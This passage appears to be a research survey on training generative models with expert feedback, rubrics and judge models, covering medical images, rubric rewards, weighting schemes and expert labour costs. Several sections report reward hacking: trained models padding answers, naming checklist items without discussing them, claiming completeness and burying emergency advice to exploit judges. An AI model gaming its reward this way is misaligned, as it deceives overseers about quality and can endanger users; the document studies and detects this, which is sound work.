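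Two physicians also ranked synthetic chest X-rays from the competing methods in 100 cases, without knowing which method had made each image. They put CRAFT first in 67% of cases, well above chance. Yet X-rays were one of the two kinds of image where the classifier gained only about two correct answers. The physicians may have noticed improvements that made no difference to the classifier.

CRAFT's checklist for skin images, supposedly written by a model, may draw partly on an expert's work. Much of it matches the dermatologist's checklist from the earlier MAGIC study, in places word for word. For example, both describe one form of basal cell carcinoma as a "flat scaly patch with a raised edge". The two papers share an author, which may explain the overlap. CRAFT's checklists for the other three kinds of image have no counterpart in MAGIC.

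Neither study trained a version of its generator on direct expert verdicts, so they can't show whether checklists work better or worse than marking like the pathologist's for blood cells. CRAFT also didn't show that a model writes better criteria than a dermatologist. In its comparison with preference training, a different judge, MedGemma, chose between images made in advance, and Chung and colleagues don't mention giving MedGemma a checklist.

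### Turning a rubric into a reward

For text, each prompt can have its own rubric, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to train on one. Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge model decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the weight that the answer earns:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

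One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous, and the reference answer recommends about 150. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign in training, the rubric looks like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
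|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's own figures | 0.7 |
| Says what the test result means | 0.3 |

An answer that met every other criterion but recommended 400 mEq would still earn 4.3 of the 5.3 points, or 81%. Under the weighted sum, a wrong dose only lowers the score, even though it makes the answer unsafe. A team could instead give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten, which worked best overall in their experiments.

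Gunjal and colleagues trained several copies of the generator (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) with different rewards. During training, each copy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them for reinforcement learning. The researchers then used the physicians' checklists to test the copies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
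|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. This is despite the advantage they should have had, since the final test used rubrics from the same project. An expert can therefore pass on much of what a rubric needs by writing a good answer, and leave a model to break it into criteria.

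The differences near the bottom of the table are too small to rank those rewards, because apparently identical set-ups score 35.9% in one of the paper's tables and 37.2% in another. In another test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost as high as the score from the physicians' rubrics. The models that wrote these rubrics are all old now, and newer ones may need even less help.

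The generator did worse when Gunjal and colleagues used one generic rubric for every prompt, with items such as whether the answer was concise, than when they used a separate rubric for each.

### When a model's own criteria miss the point

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger difference between human- and model-written rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that already had a recorded human preference. Nine annotators wrote rubrics from the instructions, without seeing the answers. Two of them drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. Seven judge models then predicted which answer people had preferred, first with no rubric, then with their own, and finally with the human one.

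| Judge model | Gain from human over own | Human rubric | Its own rubric | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.3 | 84.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.3 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 27.3 | 85.3% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 27.1 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.7 | 73.4% | 46.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.9 | 84.2% | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 22.1 | 82.5% | 60.4% | 57.3% |

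Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance because Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs to mislead them. In many pairs, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident, so these figures don't show how often a judge would go wrong on ordinary outputs. The results also may not carry over to rubrics written by doctors or lawyers. Over a third of the tasks are everyday chat, and most of the rest are coding, science and mathematics. The annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields.

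A rubric written by a model can reverse the verdict reached with a human-written one. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wants the code "to handle all the cases". No short program could do that, so the human rubric requires an answer to admit this, say which queries it covers, and provide code for those. The model's rubric requires the complete coverage the user requested and adds demands the user never made, such as a particular code library. One answer presents a partial converter as complete. The other explains the problem and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries. This second answer wins under the human rubric but loses to the misleading one under the model's rubric.

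The example is not clear-cut. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe what seems to be the same task as a case where a judge using a human rubric wrongly chose an answer whose conversion code consisted only of comments. If that was the honest answer, it had hardly any working code, and reasonable programmers might disagree about which answer was better.

Another user asks what "120000 for 30 year" will come to in savings but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic with a guessed rate. In both cases the model wrote criteria for completing the task but none for checking whether it could be completed.

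On a random 100 of the pairs, two human annotators also judged the answers by each kind of rubric:

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing Gemini's rubric with the human-written one improved accuracy by about 30 points, whether a person or Gemini applied it. Having a person apply the rubric instead of Gemini improved accuracy by only 7 to 9 points. On tasks like these, a specialist's time is better spent writing the criteria than applying them. But the researchers didn't test how well people did without a rubric, so some of the 31-point drop when people used Gemini's rubric may have come from having to follow bad instructions.

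Gemini-3-Flash was right 75% of the time with only two human-written criteria per task, chosen at random, compared with about 58% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four of its own rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

Judges also made mistakes even when the criteria were good. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete, reusable code that the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding, which would also deal with the wrong bicarbonate dose.

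### Expert guidance for many rubrics at once

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt may not save an expert much time compared with marking the answers. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore asked financial experts for guidance that applies to many questions, such as what counts as evidence and how to divide the points. Models used this guidance to draft criteria for 200 kinds of task, and experts screened the drafts. The lead authors work at LinqAlpha, a company whose analysts took part in the study.

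For each new question, a writer model looks up or calculates the correct figures and drafts a rubric. A reviewer model from a different developer reopens every source and repeats every calculation. Code enforces the experts' fixed rules, such as giving more than half the points to what the user asked for. If the rubric fails these checks and the models can't repair it, a person intervenes.

Lee and colleagues compared their rubrics with expert rubrics on three financial benchmarks. Their rubrics included 61%, 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria with the right expected value, compared with 33%, 33% and 46% for the best rival method. The rival methods' criteria often named the right topic but left out the figure. If a criterion requires a company's debt ratio but doesn't give the correct value, it can't be used to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

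On the first benchmark, excluding ties, FinAutoRubric's rubrics also put about 81% of answer pairs in the same order as the experts' rubrics, compared with about 76% for the best rival. But FinAutoRubric's scores differed from the experts' by 19 points on average, too much to apply the experts' pass mark to them.

Removing the bank of 200 tasks lowered the share of expert criteria covered on that benchmark only from 61% to 56%, while removing the repeated reviews lowered it to 42%. Lee and colleagues kept the experts' general principles in both tests and didn't try the system without any expert guidance, so the full value of that guidance remains unknown.

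In a blind test on 45 questions, three in-house analysts each preferred FinAutoRubric's rubrics to the original expert ones. This may be partly because the expert rubrics contained some confirmed errors. Since expert rubrics can be wrong, disagreement with one doesn't always count against the alternative.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried to improve rubrics without asking experts to write any guidance. The authors work for Handshake AI, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Their system drafts five rubrics and tests each criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one:

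$$e(c)=\text{pass rate of strong answers}-\text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

It keeps the draft with the highest average $e$, adds criteria for anything the draft missed, and removes criteria that weak answers pass noticeably more often than strong ones. This works only to the extent that the stronger model's answers are better. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will also be kept.

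Rubricon's rubrics ranked answers more like the experts' rubrics than any rival method's did, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.39 for the next best. The agreement is still modest, since a correlation of 1 would mean the same order every time. On RubricBench, Rubricon scored only 59.8%, even though that figure leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores. The best rival scored 59.3%, while the seven judges in the original experiment scored 73% to 85% with human rubrics.

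Experts still contributed to Rubricon, which received physicians' example answers for health questions and experts' step-by-step reasoning for law and finance. Such material may also have helped a rival rubric writer in the study. Its correlation with the experts' rubrics rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on health and from 0.23 to 0.35 on law and finance when it received this material along with sample answers from models. Tkachenko and colleagues describe another system, RubricRAG, which looks up existing rubrics for similar questions and gives them to a model as examples.

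Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. Their employer benefits if companies keep paying for expert review, but their results support the advice.

### Does agreement with experts produce a better model?

These studies measure different things, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | What experts supplied | Compared rubrics or judges with experts? | Trained a generator? |
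|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Checklists for 20 conditions | No | Yes |
| CRAFT | Officially nothing | No | Yes |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Rubrics or reference answers | Yes, in a separate test of judges | Yes, including on physicians' rubrics |
| RubricBench | A rubric for each task | Yes, on misleading pairs | No |
| FinAutoRubric | General guidance | Yes | No |
| Rubricon | Example answers or reasoning, for some tasks | Yes | Yes, but not on expert rubrics |

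Only Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a generator on human rubrics and another on model-written ones, and they found little difference. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 22 to 28 points, but they used the rubrics for judging, not training. The misleading pairs explain some of that difference but probably not all of it, since Rubricon's modest correlations come from answers that nobody had selected to be misleading.

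A rubric that often disagrees with experts can still improve a generator if its mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose it picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. Over 1,000 comparisons, it pushes the generator the right way about 600 times and the wrong way about 400, for a net of 200 pushes in the right direction. Chance would seldom change that net by more than about 60. But mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out. A rubric that always rewards false claims of completeness will teach the generator to make them, even if the tasks where this happens are too rare to affect the rubric's average score.

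Rubricon's training test fits this account. Tkachenko and colleagues used Rubricon's rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, then scored it on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The percentages they report imply that its score rose from about 61% to 73%, compared with 70% for the same model trained on the best rival's rubrics. Rubricon's rubrics produced this large improvement even though their correlation with the physicians' rubrics on these health questions was only 0.39.

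A higher average isn't enough to show that model-written criteria are safe to train on. In RubricBench's safety tasks, Gemini-3-Flash was right 25% to 29% of the time with its own rubrics and 89% to 91% with human ones. Systematic mistakes are more serious because a generator can learn to exploit gaps in a rubric. An expert with little time could look first at prompts where a literal answer would be a mistake, such as impossible requests, missing facts and questions a responsible professional would refuse to answer.

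### Yes-or-no verdicts, rankings, marked regions and checklists

Experts can also give feedback on individual outputs in several forms.

| Form | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the output is acceptable | What was wrong with it |
| Ranking | Which outputs are better, even if all are poor | Whether any of them is acceptable |
| Marked region | Where the fault is | Faults of omission, such as a missing warning, which have no location |
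| Checklist | Which requirement the output failed | Any fault that isn't on the list |

More detailed feedback isn't always more efficient. A ranking of four images has 24 possible results, and yes-or-no verdicts on them have 16, so a ranking contains only slightly more information. If ranking takes twice as long, the expert would provide more information in the same time by giving verdicts on more images.

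In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared detailed and simple feedback on images made from text prompts. For a fixed budget, detailed feedback sometimes produced worse models. It helped in controlled settings where the researchers knew which attributes mattered. A dermatologist's checklist identifies those attributes, which may be why detailed feedback worked so well in MAGIC.

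The training method also has to use the detail in the criteria. MAGIC collected five marks per image but kept only which image in each pair had the higher total. An image with the wrong colour and texture counted the same as one with the wrong shape and type of lesion. The item on location could seldom decide which image won, because both showed the same part of the same body. The generator never received the separate answers, so the five questions may have helped mainly by making GPT-4o look more carefully.

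A compromise is to ask human experts for a yes or no and, after each no, the first fault they noticed. The pathologist in the blood-cell study could have done this with one more click on each rejected image. Someone could then have used the most common faults to write a checklist for a judge model to apply.

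## How a model learns to exploit an automated signal

An automated judge can agree with experts on 99% of a generator's outputs and still be a bad training signal. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including any that the judge overrates. If the overrated outputs score highest, they can go from very rare to typical while the average score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

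Suppose a generator produces three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Judge's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 9% | 8 | 8 |
| Overrated | 1% | 9 | 2 |

At the reinforcement-learning optimum described earlier, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Here $r$ is the judge's score, and a smaller $\beta$ means that training pushes the model harder towards high-scoring answers.

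| Training | Overrated answers | Judge's average score | Expert's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| $\beta=1$ | 17% | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 44% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 86% | 8.9 | 2.8 |

Light training helps by the expert's standard too, because good answers also become more common. Harder training then replaces the good answers with overrated ones, which requires no intention to deceive. The judge is the same throughout, and it would still agree with the expert on 99% of the original generator's answers, but on only 14% of the last generator's.

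### Reward models trained on expert verdicts

A generator can exploit a reward model in the same way, even if experts made all the judgements used to train it. The reward model is trained on only some of the possible outputs and must extrapolate to the rest. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, it may score a rambling answer above a good short one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the scores it gives, whether or not people would prefer the results.

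In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made early measurements of how a generator exploits a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a generator against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Because the gold model was right by definition, the study couldn't measure what happens when experts make mistakes, which a generator can also exploit.

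Adding more comparisons helps only slowly, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In its theory, the largest real improvement that $M$ comparisons can support grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that limit by only about 40%. The distance a generator can safely move from its starting point, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with $\log M$. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the theory well, but a model again supplied the preferences.

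The pathologist's reward model for blood cells was probably at less risk of being exploited than these, because Sun and colleagues trained on a fixed set of outputs. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs, which the reward model can score wrongly.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested in May 2026 whether using a judge model with a written rubric stops a model from exploiting the training signal. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions against two different judges, each marking answers criterion by criterion. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers by the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

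To measure exploitation, they looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't 25 training steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight,

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

If the judge newly awards 200 points and the whole panel rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%.

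| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training, but by the end of training the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit the judge gave. The rejected share rose in the same way for larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

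The rate can rise even without exploitation, because a judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria wrongly even if the generator hasn't changed, and these mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once real progress slows. But other evidence also points to exploitation. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physicians' checklists, the generator trained against the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter of the gain, but its own figures give about a fifth.) The generator trained against the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

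Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For the bicarbonate question described earlier, it might accept a dose without the four-hour period the criterion also requires.
- In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, such as the reason for giving a partial dose when the answer merely recommends one.
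- In 29%, it accepted something on the right topic without checking the exact claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

A strong judge still didn't guarantee better answers. When the panel of three models used the rubrics to compare answers to medical questions, it preferred those from the generator trained against the strong judge for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained generator's answers for 78.4%. The panel rated the trained generator's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Training had lengthened them from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

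But the judges without rubrics were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions may have favoured the untrained generator. On HealthBench prompts, these judges preferred the untrained generator in only about 57% of the cases they could decide, so the size of the reversal depends on the questions.

### Better coverage but worse answers

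*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a similar reversal using physician-written criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with model-written rubrics, adding up the points for each criterion. They then measured its rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on the checklists for individual conversations. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' widely applicable criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept the appropriateness criteria out of training.

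Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so a team that checked only the physicians' checklists would have seen an improvement.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion requires that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

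Models applied the physicians' criteria, and no clinician marked the answers. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other on an earlier set of answers (a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65). But that set didn't come from a generator trained in this way. Other judges found smaller falls:

| Judge applying the physicians' criteria | Untrained | Trained | Change |
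|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |
| Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |

There was a fall under all three judges, so its direction is fairly certain, but its size isn't. The fall was smallest under the judge most closely related to the training judge, so a team that checks its results with a related judge may miss most of the damage.

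The effect also depends on the subject. On a separate set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### How adding up points can reward the wrong answer

Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for one critical criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and 4 points for each of five easy criteria, such as reminders to rest and drink water. Answer A misses the critical criterion and meets all the easy ones. Answer B meets the critical criterion and two easy ones.

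Adding up the points gives A 20 out of 28 and B 16, so training favours A, the answer without the emergency advice. If the critical criterion is instead grouped with the two easy ones that B meets, and the group's 16 points are awarded only when all three are met, A gets only the 12 points from the other three easy criteria, while B still gets 16.

| Answer | Points added up | Critical criterion grouped with two easy ones |
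|---|---|---|
| A: misses the critical criterion, meets all five easy ones | 20/28 | 12/28 |
| B: meets the critical criterion and the two easy ones in its group | 16/28 | 16/28 |
| C: meets the critical criterion and two other easy ones | 16/28 | 8/28 |

Answer C shows how grouping can go wrong. It includes the emergency advice but scores below A, because it misses the two easy criteria that happened to be in the critical group. Someone has to decide which requirements belong together. It would be safer to give no points to an answer that misses the critical criterion, as with the wrong bicarbonate dose. A would then score 0, and B and C would each keep 16.

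Raising the weight of the critical criterion to 24 points would also fix the order in this example, since A would score 20 out of 44 and B 32. But when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, appropriateness stayed at about 25. This may be because the trained model often gave the critical advice but buried it, which a larger weight doesn't discourage.

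### Are the rubrics incomplete, or are the scores combined badly?

These failures have two possible explanations, and experts would need to do different work depending on which is right. Mahmoud and colleagues think that rubrics leave too much out. In the rubrics they studied, about 90% of the weight was for including something and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a generator can earn most of the points by adding material. If this is the main problem, experts have to add the missing criteria.

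*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to how the points are combined. That would be cheaper to fix, because a language model can group existing criteria without new expert work. The researchers tried several ways of combining the same medical criteria. They also tried adding one general criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness after training; the untrained model scored 54.1.

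| How the criteria become a score | Original criteria | With the general criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Points added up | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | – |
| Grouped and rewritten, with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The second row best isolates the effect of grouping, because rewriting the criteria can also change what they require. Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and adding the general criterion alone recovered 8.2. Rewritten groups with the general criterion recovered 17.1, so the two changes seem to fix largely different problems. Neither explanation alone accounts for the full loss, and with both changes the trained model still scored 11 points below the untrained one.

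The 8.2 points may overstate the value of the added criterion, since it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria in the final test. On the other hand, the criterion was one general sentence, the same for every question, so the experiment didn't test what experts could achieve by finding the gaps in each rubric.

The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. Answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, scoring 27.1. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than two points, so the generator had learned little.

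The researchers found part of the problem before any training, using an inexpensive test. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward, on a 100-point scale, changed. Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little.

| Edit | Points added up | Grouped, wording unchanged | Grouped and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
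| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for just naming an item. But deleting the key advice barely lowered the score under any of the three methods, perhaps because other parts of the answer still implied it. A team can run this test on its own rubric in an afternoon, and the test would be more useful if an expert suggested a few dangerous edits.

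Regrouping is worth trying first because it takes so little expert time, though experts are still needed to say what an answer must not contain and to check the groups. It has limits outside medicine. In science, grouping the criteria as originally worded recovered only about 3 points, compared with 7.5 when a model also rewrote them. For questions that call for a broad survey of research, adding up points gave slightly better coverage than regrouping.

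Grouping the criteria can also depend on a skill that judges often lack. The most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was to count a two-part requirement as met when only one part was. The judge in the grouping experiment had to decide whether every criterion in a group was met. Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion, and having a program apply the grouping rule, would probably be more reliable.

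Some newer methods change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the generator's errors.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tests a remedy that needs no new criteria or groups. At each training step, a program removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for each prompt before calculating the reward. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

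Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have shown that it's why the method works.

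Qwen3-8B was trained against GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored it every 20 steps on questions from outside the training set. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores and its average scores over steps 400 to 600.

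| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In medicine, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better result than dropout's average late in training. So dropout is most useful when a team can't afford regular checks by a stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

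The gain in medicine may also be chance, because nearly every result comes from a single training run. The researchers did repeat one setting on a smaller model, with half the medical criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2%, but the second averaged 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Dropping similar criteria together often worked better than dropping each one independently. If a rubric repeats a requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Dropping all three together removes it half the time. Neither method can help with a fault that no criterion covers. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none.

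### Warning signs during training

The training judge's score is almost useless for detecting exploitation, because it rises whether the model is improving or exploiting the judge. Several other signs are more informative, though each can raise a false alarm.

| Warning sign | What researchers saw | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge's score stalls or falls while the training judge's score rises | A fall from 31% in medicine while the training judge's score reached 72% | The stronger judge may misjudge the new style of answer |
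| Stronger judges reject more of the newly awarded credit | A rise from 39% to 65% | The share can also rise when real progress slows |
| Answers become much longer | Growth from 3,000 to 11,700 characters | Answers also grew in the run with a strong judge, where the panel's score kept rising |
| Answers start to follow one template | Repeated headings and placeholder lists | Some tasks have a standard format |
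| Text seems to address the grader | Claims that the answer is complete, or lists of points it never discusses | The user may have asked for a plan or summary |

The last row draws on *OPD Before RL* (2026), which tells a judge how to recognise such shortcuts. Other shortcuts it describes are mentioning the rubric and repeating a criterion's keywords without the substance.

The first sign is usually the best one to track because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount can't make one score fall while the other rises. The check is affordable because the stronger judge only has to mark a sample at intervals. It should start early: in a repeat of the medical training for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

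Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a check that needs no outside judge. At intervals, they gave the generator the rubric, sampled answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers were under the same generator without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the generator learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. But this check can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, since it only compares the generator without the rubric to the same generator with it.

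A stronger judge using the same rubric will also miss flaws that the rubric doesn't cover. To catch them, a team can have people or models compare some answers from before and after training without the rubric, or score those answers on criteria that experts write and developers keep out of training. If the team later adds one of these checks to the reward, the generator can learn to exploit it too, and the team will need a new one.

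## Dividing a limited budget of expert time

A team may want experts to write criteria, check the judge model and look for exploitation during training, but it can seldom afford as much of each as it would like. How much the experts can accomplish within the budget depends on their hourly rate, how long each verdict takes, which outputs they see, and when they see them.

### What expert time costs

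Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit specialists and sell their time to AI developers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors and cooks. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* puts Handshake's yearly revenue from this work at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million.

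Pay of $1,000 an hour is exceptional. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reports a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with most between $35 and $150. The site is a job board that also sells recruiting, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn. Rates vary widely by platform. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

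Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that 60–70% of what clients pay Mercor goes to contractors, so an hour of expert time costs the client about 1.4 to 1.7 times the expert's pay. The last column below applies that range to every row, although other companies may charge differently.

| Specialist | Advertised pay per hour | Estimated price to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | Up to $570–670 |
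| Physician | $200 | $290–330 |
| Finance expert | $150 | $210–250 |
| Programmer grading AI-written code | Up to $100 | Up to $140–170 |
| Geophysicist | $80–90 | $110–150 |
| Biologist with a PhD | $60–80 | $90–130 |

The attorney's rate comes from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). The physician, finance and biology rates come from gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* The physician listing was for a short survey, so labelling may pay differently. The other two rates come from December 2026 adverts on AITraining.jobs, *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* and *Geophysics Expert*.

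The time each verdict takes matters even more than the hourly rate. At $300 an hour, a ten-second verdict on a cell image costs 83 cents, while ten minutes spent on a legal judgment costs $50.

*JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or about 4 cents each. That is a historical price, and the cost of a judgement now depends on the model and the length of its input and output. Strong judges can still be expensive. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an October study of judge models, stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge because of its cost.

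Some of the expert time a team buys produces no usable labels. According to Lambert, a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Teams often discard much of the early batches while they and the supplier settle the instructions. If a third of the labels are unusable, each usable label costs 50% more. Having a second expert check every label doubles the price, but checking a random tenth adds only 10%.

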